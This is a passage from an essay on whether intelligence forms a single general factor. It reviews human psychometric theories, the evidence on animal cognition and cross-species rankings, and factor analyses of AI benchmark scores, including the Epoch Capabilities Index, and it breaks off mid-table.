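There is strong evidence that intelligence test scores predict later outcomes. According to Deary and colleagues, some studies have found correlations of up to 0.8 between scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. Scores also correlate moderately with how well people learn and perform their jobs. A person who scores 15 IQ points higher in youth typically has a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of various illnesses and of death over the following decades. The correlation between childhood scores and mortality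 is only about 0.15 to 0.2, much weaker than the one with school results.

Specific abilities can predict narrow outcomes better than the general factor does. Beier and colleagues describe an analysis of 219 German students in which the general factor best predicted overall school performance, while verbal reasoning best predicted marks in English. This advantage for verbal reasoning did not appear when the same students were analysed with a second method, so this finding, too, depends on the choice of method.

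Shalizi accepts for the sake of argument that IQ predicts grades and salaries, but replies that a useful predictor need not be a cause. One could combine IQ, physical fitness and good looks into a single score. All three are more or less positively correlated and help people succeed, so the combined score would probably predict success even better than IQ does, but nobody would conclude that it measures a single trait.

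### What might produce the correlations

The traditional view is that g is a real property of people that raises or lowers their performance on every test. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the tests, on this view, to cheap thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because they all respond to the temperature. The alternative is that g is more like an economic index, which summarises how businesses are doing but does not make any of them succeed.

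Researchers who think the general factor (g) has a common cause have proposed mental speed, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time), attention and the energy supply of cells. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, note that nobody has found a single process that correlates perfectly with g or accounts for all the correlations between tests.

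Genetic research gives the common cause some support, but it also fits Thomson's theory. Deary and colleagues report a study of seven tests in which a general genetic factor explained an average of 58 per cent of the genetic variation, with a range of 9 to 95 per cent for individual tests. Thomson's theory would also predict a general genetic factor, because tests that draw on the same processes share the genes that affect those processes. Showing that g is heritable doesn't help establish a common cause either. Shalizi points out that adding a person's height to the level of fat in their blood gives a meaningless number that is still heritable, because both parts are.

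A common cause could also lie outside the brain. Shalizi imagines three skills that depend on separate brain regions and genes, and that people can train independently. Good nutrition and schooling might improve all three, and illness and stress might harm them. The general factor would then measure the quality of a person's upbringing.

Thomson developed his dice experiments into the sampling theory, which holds that the mind has many elementary "bonds" and that tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). Later reviewers accept that, statistically, it explains the positive manifold as well as a common cause does.

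Van der Maas and colleagues list several objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended g. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they presumably use few bonds. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to use many of the same bonds, but scores on the two tasks often correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability instead of weakening many. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust the facts behind these objections are.

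Shalizi mentions a different problem with Thomson's model. Tests simulated with it easily passed the check for a single factor, but real intelligence tests fail that check. The simple model therefore leaves out the clusters of related tests in the middle of the hierarchy.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a more specific version of sampling, in 2016. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues explain that tests draw on two kinds of process. Some are useful only for one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others, called executive processes, control attention in many kinds of task, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. No single process is necessary for every test, but the tests share enough executive processes that they all correlate.

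The theory also holds that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle has both spatial and executive demands, and someone has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the first and a 30 per cent chance of meeting the second. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 0.30. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck on many different tests. The theory fits the strong correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning and, unlike Thomson's theory, explains why there are broad abilities between the tests and g.

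Direct tests have been less favourable. If several independent attention processes produce g, each should explain a part of it that the others do not. Troche and colleagues tested this by giving 228 adults 18 short intelligence tests and measuring their sustained attention, selective attention and speed in simple decisions. All three measures were related to g, but they explained the same part of it. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, measured how well 237 young adults suppressed distractions, switched between tasks and cleared outdated information from memory. These abilities had weak and inconsistent correlations with fluid reasoning, between −0.22 and 0.02. The theory predicts negative correlations because the measures were response times. General speed had somewhat stronger correlations with fluid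 reasoning, between −0.17 and −0.36.

Neither study refutes the theory, because other executive processes might fit it better. Conway and colleagues also argue that standard attention tasks are bad at measuring differences between people, since psychologists designed them for experiments. But they admit that the theory does not yet specify which executive processes matter, and until it does, its defenders can always blame a negative result on the choice of tasks.

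**Mutualism.** Van der Maas and colleagues put forward a theory in 2006 that needs no overlap between tests. Abilities start out independent but help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, for example, and following arguments teaches the child new words. Their model borrows equations from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from one another. Each ability grows until it settles at

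x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij · x_j, summed over the other abilities,

where K_i is the level it would reach by itself and M_ij is how much it gains from ability j.

Suppose there are only two abilities, and each gains 0.2 points for every point of the other. Without this interaction, Anna would reach a limit of 96 in vocabulary and 48 in reasoning. With it, she reaches 110 and 70, since 96 + 0.2 × 70 = 110 and 48 + 0.2 × 110 = 70. Ben's limits are both 96, so he reaches 120 in both abilities. His vocabulary is ten points higher than Anna's because his reasoning is better. If the two limits are uncorrelated across the population and vary equally, the final abilities have a correlation of 0.38.

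When there are many abilities, weak links between only some of them are enough to make all the correlations positive. The mutualism model is therefore compatible with the finding that training one ability usually improves only closely related ones, and only slightly. It also accounts for the finding that genes explain more of the differences in intelligence among adults than among children. Gilles Gignac objected that g is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism implies that the correlations should develop over childhood. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that this premise was mistaken.

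They have also proved that if all the links are equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single common cause with equal loadings. More tests and larger samples of the same kind therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. Following children over time might, because mutualism predicts that a gain in one ability leads to later gains in others.

*More than "just 1 g"* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026), the most recent proposal, combines a common cause with an index. It starts from a puzzle about fluid and crystallised ability. As a broad ability, fluid reasoning is often statistically indistinguishable from g, but the individual tests with the highest loadings tend to be those that depend on knowledge. In the 2004 study of three batteries, the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle reputed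 to be an especially good measure of g, had a loading of only 0.67.

Sarraf and colleagues suggest that there are two general factors. One is a real cause that works mainly through fluid reasoning, and the other is a by-product of the many processes that help people acquire knowledge. As evidence, they found that knowledge tests form a more tightly connected network than reasoning tests do. They also found, in four combined genetic datasets, that genetic effects bypassing the main general factor were larger for knowledge tests. They describe the second factor in these data as weak. The tighter network might also have a simpler explanation, such as differences in schooling that affect many kinds of knowledge together.

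## Animal minds and the idea of a single scale of intelligence

The general factor in human test scores, g, describes how people differ from one another, so it does not show how people compare with a machine. Comparing species is closer to comparing people with machines, because a crow and a chimpanzee have different senses, bodies and brains. If researchers could rank all animals on a single scale of intelligence, they might be able to place a machine on it too.

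### Abilities that come apart

Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird of the crow family, stores thousands of seeds for the winter and is very good at finding them again. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina cites the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who notes that this talent does not extend to other kinds of memory. Nutcrackers are no better than their relatives, and sometimes worse, at remembering the colours of objects or where other birds have hidden food. Shettleworth concludes that they are good at a skill they need to survive rather than exceptionally intelligent.

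In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory task. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen and turned into white squares after as little as a fifth of a second. The player then had to touch the squares in numerical order. At the shortest exposure, Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time and the students about 40 per cent. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Two years later, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after extensive practice.

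*The evolution of general intelligence*, a 2017 review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, contains a broader comparison. In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools, and others were social, such as learning from a demonstration or following someone's gaze. Chimpanzees and children did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both species of ape. A test with only physical tasks would therefore put chimpanzees level with children, and each social task added would tend to move the children further ahead.

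### Macphail's hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in the 1980s that vertebrates do not differ in intellect, except that humans have language. He argued that when one species does better than another on a test, the cause may be a "contextual variable", such as how hungry the animals are, how much they fear the equipment or how well they can see it.

Attention and motivation often affect how well animals do on tests of intelligence. Female marmosets and tamarins solve more problems than males, but Burkart and colleagues report that the difference disappears once researchers allow for how much attention the animals pay to the test. Monkeys can also seem forgetful when they have only two places to choose from, because guessing gets them food half the time and so they have less reason to remember than when there are many places.

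Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute, since a defender can always suggest a contextual variable that nobody has measured. Burkart and colleagues think reversal learning is less open to this objection than most tasks. An animal first learns which of two options has food, and the experimenter moves the food to the other option only after the animal reaches a set standard. Poor eyesight might delay the first stage, but every animal has learned to tell the options apart before the food is moved. In an analysis of 24 groups of primates, reversal learning was the task most closely associated with overall performance. This is evidence against Macphail, although hunger or fear might still affect how quickly an animal abandons its old choice.

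### General factors within a species

Researchers have also looked for a general factor by giving several tests to many members of one species, as psychologists do with people. These are some of their results.

| Animals | Number in study | Tasks | Variance described by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56 | 5 | 38% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% |
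| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% |
| Pigeons | 22 | 3 | 44–45% |
| Pheasants | 31 | 9 | 24%, no more than chance |

The evidence is strongest for mice. Their general factor correlates with working memory and attention, and it predicts how well a mouse can work out what a new item means by ruling out familiar ones. Training a mouse's working memory raises its general factor. In a study of 43 mice, the factor did not simply reflect fear, general activity or physical fitness.

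The pigeon result is much weaker. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested how well pigeons learned pairs of pictures, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, adapted when the rewarded colour changed, and reacted to a light. Their analysis of all four tasks gave two components of similar size, each with some negative loadings. A factor resembling g appeared only when they left out the reaction-time task, which may have measured movement more than thinking. Two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task, and learning pairs of pictures had a loading of no more than 0.25 on this factor. Flaim and Blaisdell acknowledge that they had too few birds for a firm conclusion.

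Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2010, they found two factors in chimpanzees and three in children, with no general factor in either. Since their method did not find a general factor in humans, the result is not strong evidence that chimpanzees lack one. A 2014 study gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the same tasks and did find a general factor, and the result held when 86 of them took the tests again two years later. However, the factor was clear in the original statistical solution but seemed to be missing after a "rotation", a standard adjustment that makes separate factors easier to tell apart.

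### How the choice of tasks creates a factor

van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, studied 31 pheasants that they had raised in identical conditions. A single factor for all nine tasks described no more of the variance than chance would produce. They then tried all 84 ways of choosing six tasks out of the nine. In 14 of these sets, one factor passed the same check against chance and described between 28.6 and 35.5 per cent of the variance, which is similar to the figures that other researchers have taken as evidence of g.

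All 14 sets that produced a factor included the same three tasks: pecking through paper to reach a worm, catching a worm attached to the moving hand of a clock, and the first of two reversal tasks. None of the 64 sets that left out any of these tasks produced a factor. A researcher who happened to choose one of the 14 sets might have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

The pheasants performed inconsistently even on nearly identical tasks. The correlation between two colour-learning tasks that differed only in their colours was −0.07. A later pheasant study, *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, found one factor across four related colour tasks, but most of the correlations were again weak.

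Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures rather than using factor analysis. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They describe this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

This low average may seem to conflict with factors that describe 30 or 40 per cent of the variance, but both can be true. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

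(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

For six tests with a correlation of 0.185, the first principal component explains 32 per cent of the variance in scores. Even six unrelated tests would give 17 per cent. A share of 40 per cent is also easier to reach with fewer tests, since it requires an average correlation of 0.25 for five tests but 0.34 for eleven. The figures for animals may therefore look like those for humans even though the underlying correlations are weaker.

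Weak correlations could also result from unreliable tests. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.5, but only 40 per cent of the variance in each test reflects the ability and the rest is noise, the scores will have a correlation of 0.2. The pheasants' inconsistency on near-identical tasks suggests that unreliability is a serious problem. Poirier and colleagues' average is therefore good evidence that existing tests have not revealed a strong general factor in animals, but weaker evidence that no such factor exists.

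### Why a factor within a species is not a scale across species

Even a perfect general factor within every species would not provide a way to rank the species. Suppose three birds from each of two imaginary species take a test of memory for places and a test of memory for colours.

| Bird | Places | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarder 1 | 70 | 30 |
| Hoarder 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Hoarder 3 | 90 | 50 |
| Forager 1 | 30 | 70 |
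| Forager 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Forager 3 | 50 | 90 |

Within each species the two tests have a correlation of 1, so a single factor describes all the differences between its birds. Across all six birds the correlation is −0.71. The hoarders score higher overall if places count for more, the foragers if colours do, and the species tie if the weights are equal. The existence of a general factor within each species does not determine which weights to use.

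Individual ability scores have a similar problem. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the usual statistical models estimate ability relative to the population that supplied the data. Scores from different populations are therefore not properly comparable, even if both populations took the same tests.

The factors may also measure different things in different species. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that learning which of two cues leads to food is related to the general factor in mice and birds, but in an early study of children, a similarly simple task was unrelated to IQ. In people, the relationship appears with harder tasks, such as learning several words that go with one cue. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that a task that seems simple to people may be demanding for an animal that has never seen anything like it.

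### Rankings of primate species

Researchers can look for a single scale across species by comparing species averages instead of individuals. Burkart and colleagues call a factor found this way G, to distinguish it from g within a species. One analysis covered 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of laboratory task. A single G correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings, with great apes at the top. Another study used records of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and finding hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance, and it correlated with the G from the laboratory tasks.

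This is the best evidence for a scale of animal intelligence, but it covers only one order of mammals. The share of variance also depends partly on including species as different as lemurs and apes, since a more varied sample usually produces a stronger factor. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of 99 individuals from seven species of apes and monkeys, found no general factor across 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that several of these species may be too similar in G for the differences to show.

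A ranking could also arise without any general ability. Suppose one species can use tools, a second can use tools and deceive rivals, and a third can do both and also learn by watching. These species form a perfect scale even if each skill depends on a separate part of the brain. Burkart and colleagues reply that specialised skills need little brain tissue, so such a scale should not be closely related to brain size, whereas G is. G also correlates with self-control. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) responds that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, which does not justify conclusions about how minds work or evolved. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) also objects to ranking species by cognitive ability.

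The correlations with brain size and self-control make it less likely that the skills are unrelated, but they do not identify a single cause. Larger brains, for example, might improve several separate abilities at once.

### Exploring, exploiting and caring

According to the Santa Fe Institute (2025), which hosted a lecture by the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, she argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", only multiple intelligences with their own trade-offs. Children explore widely while adults protect them. Adults use what they know to gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. Each stage of life needs motives and ways of thinking that conflict with those of the others. Gopnik sees a similar division in AI, where systems with internal rewards for exploring can help to discover truths, while large language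 models transmit culture.

Halina describes experiments by Gopnik and colleagues in which adults were less willing than children to adopt an unfamiliar hypothesis, even when it fitted the evidence better. Children therefore did better on problems with unusual solutions. Adults' caution makes sense when a familiar idea is usually right, but it can leave them with a merely adequate solution.

Neither approach is always better. Suppose an animal knows a feeding place that yields 5 seeds a day, and has just noticed another that is equally likely to yield 8 a day or none. With one day to feed, it should stay where it is, because the new place yields 4 seeds on average. With ten days, it should try the new place and then keep to the better one. This yields an average of 4 + 9 × 6.5 = 62.5 seeds, compared with 50 for staying.

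An animal that took account of the time left would make the right choice in both cases, which neither "always stay" nor "always explore" does. A trade-off between two actions therefore does not rule out a general ability to choose between them. Gopnik makes the stronger claim that the stages of life need different kinds of mind. If she is right, no mind can be the best explorer, gatherer and carer at once. But she also says that the full sequence of stages lets people adapt to changing and variable environments, and this ability to adapt is much of what others mean by general intelligence.

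### Intelligence as an umbrella term

Halina argues that "intelligence" is an umbrella term that can direct researchers towards a broad class of behaviour but is too vague for detailed scientific work. She says that working definitions, such as Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments, are often as loose as the original concept.

One of her reasons is that having more of an ability is not always better. A woman known as AJ could remember every day of her life for decades and found the constant memories exhausting. Some neuroscientists, including Blake Richards, argue that forgetting helps people to generalise because it stops them from fitting their expectations too closely to the past. An animal that remembers more is therefore not necessarily more intelligent, and the best balance between remembering and forgetting depends on its environment.

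Halina also does not think humans can serve as the standard. The ancestors of humans and octopuses separated about 600 million years ago, so a test based on human thinking could easily miss what an octopus does well. She recommends studying particular abilities, such as learning or causal reasoning, and examining animals' errors as well as their successes. Two animals can solve the same problem in different ways, but if they also make the same mistakes, they are more likely to be using the same process.

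Even "flexibility", the usual replacement for "intelligence", may combine several abilities. In great-tailed grackles, a species of American blackbird, the ability to change behaviour did not correlate with success or speed in solving problems. This supports Halina's advice to researchers who want to explain behaviour. The finding matters less to someone who only wants to know how many tasks an animal can learn, because that question does not assume a single mechanism.

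### Flexible learning as a real difference

Animals that can learn many kinds of task differ from those with a few fixed skills, whether or not anyone can express the difference as a single number. Chimpanzees from communities that readily use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. The tool users must therefore have learned to see sticks this way, and the same capacity for learning could have given them other skills. A nutcracker has an impressive memory for where it hid seeds, but there is no sign that this memory helps it with tasks involving colours.

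Burkart and colleagues conclude that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine specialised skills with general learning, in proportions that vary between species. They suggest testing for general learning by training an animal to solve a problem in one domain and seeing whether it can apply the solution in another. At the time of their review, nobody had compared performance on such a test with the general factor in rodents or primates.

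Some species can be compared without choosing how much weight to give each task. If one species does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however much each task counts. In Herrmann's study, the children rank above the chimpanzees in this way if the tasks are treated as two groups, physical and social, because the children were level on the physical tasks and ahead on the social ones. Clark's nutcrackers and their relatives cannot be ranked this way, since each does better on some kind of memory. The result is a partial ranking, in which some species are above others and many pairs have no order. Adding tasks can only reduce the number of pairs in which one species is clearly ahead, unless the new tasks separate species that had tied on everything.

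## The general factor in AI benchmarks

All language models can attempt the same written questions, whereas few tests suit both a crow and a chimpanzee. Researchers have therefore analysed AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, much as psychologists analyse people's scores. Most have found a general factor, usually stronger than the one in human intelligence tests.

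### Hundreds of models, one main factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were near-copies, so the researchers kept only 591. The models' scores on twelve tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge all correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. For people, the paper gives an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

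The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Nine of the twelve used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Half of the tests also had more than 500 questions each, which reduces noise. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

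Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities below the general factor, like those in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, but their statistical model gave impossible results, such as negative variances. Their final model has a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor measures intelligence or achievement. A test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the test-taker, and language models may have been trained on similar problems.

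Later studies used other models and tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers a wider range of tasks, including video and computer games. Its first principal component captured only about half of the variance, and a much weaker second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from similar models, which might have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

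Burnell and colleagues, however, found three factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. As with pheasants, the number and strength of the factors depend partly on which subjects are tested and which tests are used.

Epoch AI also correlated model rankings between pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another almost as well when the two are in different categories. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

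### Why models are unlike people taking a test

The general factor describes differences between models, as g describes differences between people, so even a strong factor does not show that any model is general. Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal to define AGI as the positive manifold instead of a level of ability. Under that definition, AGI would be a feature of a collection of models, and would exist even if every model in it was very weak. This fits how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it is not what people mean when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

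The comparison with people has other problems. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models are not a random sample from a population. Companies build each one to improve on its predecessors, so recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything. This alone can make unrelated abilities correlate, as in this imaginary example.

| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
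| Old model 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Old model 2 | 30 | 10 |
| New model 1 | 70 | 90 |
| New model 2 | 90 | 70 |

Within each generation, the model that scores higher on coding scores lower on law, so the correlation is −1, but across all four models it is 0.8. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations, some of which compare models released six years apart. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

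Release dates explain only part of the general factor, however. In Krakauer's data, a steady upward trend over time accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Removing this trend lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still high. Some models are better than others of the same age at all five benchmarks.

Shared training data might explain some of what remains. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so the models may have the same knowledge and gaps. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that when at least five models failed a task in its benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. A sample of 591 models is therefore much weaker evidence than a sample of 591 unrelated people.

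Developers also tune their models to do well on the benchmarks they know their customers look at. Shalizi criticized psychologists for choosing intelligence tests that correlate with each other. AI companies can also change their models to suit the tests.

### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, though 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. To see whether the general factor had changed, Krakauer divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks: MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

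| Release dates | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company was training larger models on more data, so all abilities improved together. Companies then began to specialise. The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and these improved more at some tasks than at others.

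The figure of 64 per cent cannot support this account, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked the two middle groups by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still accounted for at least 64 per cent of the variance in one in 20 shuffles. Chance has even more influence with four models. They allow only three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Krakauer accepts that the four-model group is too small for a statistical test.

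A fairer comparison adds a fifth benchmark, of very hard science questions, and uses the two middle periods, which have seven models each. Between them, the first component's share falls from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes this to a real divergence between models, but the average score also rises from 59 to 80 per cent, and models scoring near the top of a test have less room to differ.

A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each score is the sum of a single general ability and noise with a variance of 25. If the ability has a variance of 225, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 225/250 = 0.90, and the first component of five benchmarks explains 92 per cent of the variance. If the models become more alike and the ability's variance falls to 64, the correlation drops to 64/89 = 0.72 and the share to 78 per cent. The share falls by about as much as in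 Krakauer's data, although no model has specialised.

Krakauer also infers specialisation from the correlations between benchmarks that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing the component would make most of these correlations negative even without such trade-offs. With two benchmarks, subtracting each model's average leaves one score as far above zero as the other is below it, so the correlation is always −1. With five benchmarks that have similar weights in the component and whose remaining scores vary by similar amounts, the average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

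Competition mathematics still correlates with hard science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), after the general factor is removed. This suggests two narrower abilities below the general one, as in human tests.

Krakauer would prefer to replace talk of AGI with a measure of how many dimensions intelligence has. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the components' shares of the variance, the number of dimensions is

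d = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...).

The effective number of components is 1 if one component has all the variance and 5 if five components share it equally. Between the two middle periods, it rose from 1.19 to 1.62. But like g, it describes how the test-takers differ and doesn't measure how much they can do.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Psychologists disagree about whether g causes people's scores or only summarizes them, and Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for models. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to work on separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them.

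AI's history has examples resembling both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict the next piece of text, by contrast, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

The second component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models rank high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively bad at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such data might also improve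 other abilities.

To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models have trained on. The results could also be biased, since benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them.

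Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with ten models and three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles. In another, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without checking the same box unnecessarily. The third was a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, as one would expect in a deep world. But when the matrices were pictures instead of text, the correlation with those averages was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the question, and the training data probably describe these famous tests.

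An experiment would provide better evidence than more correlations. A developer could give a model extra training in one skill, then test it on skills the training did not cover. Those other skills would improve in a deep world and stay the same in a contingent one. The real world is probably in between, with training in one skill improving some others.

The answer matters most for definitions of AGI that require an ability to learn. In a contingent world, developers could train models to do every task on a very long list without making them any better at other tasks. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board even then, but only while developers can afford to pay for each improvement.

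### How Epoch puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a single number. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks. An average would not work, because recent models rarely take old, easy benchmarks and old models never took the new ones. The index instead uses a formula like those behind modern intelligence tests:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

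C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts α_b(C_m − D_b) into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent.

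A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. For example, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and α_b is 1 for both benchmarks in this example. Model P scores 73 per cent on the old benchmark, so its capability is 1. Model Q scores 98 per cent, so its capability is 4. Q also scores 50 per cent on a new benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 4. Model R scores 88 per cent on the new benchmark, so its capability is 6. R is therefore five units above P, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

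*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch reported a week later that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2. GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

### Whether the points are equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that distances between AI capability scores, such as a 24-point advance since GPT-5, have no real meaning because AI capability has no *interval scale*. On an interval scale, every step represents the same amount of whatever the scale measures. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30.

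In the Epoch index, the S-shaped curve determines how large a gain in capability a rise in score represents. A rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 88 to 95 per cent. The choice of curve is an assumption, and other curves that fit the scores just as well would give different gaps in capability. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so another curve would give a similar overall picture.

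The bigger problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. The index rose faster from about 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis suggests that progress may seem to have accelerated partly because the tests increasingly measured what the new models were good at, but describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

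METR's *time horizon*, which has a more natural unit, is the length of task a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, the gain between these two models was larger than all previous progress in AI combined. If capability instead rises by the same amount with each doubling, the gain was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for getting from one minute to 293. The measurements do not determine which scale is right.

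Lewis seems right that phrases such as "twice as capable" or "halfway to AGI" have no clear meaning without an agreed scale. The objection is weaker against a definition of AGI with a pass mark, which only requires telling whether a system is above or below that mark. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the test measures. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones instead of an overall number, and comparing samples of models' work side by side.

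### What a single number hides

When two models have close scores, even their order can depend on the choice of tests. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index twice within about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores of the two leading models.

| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
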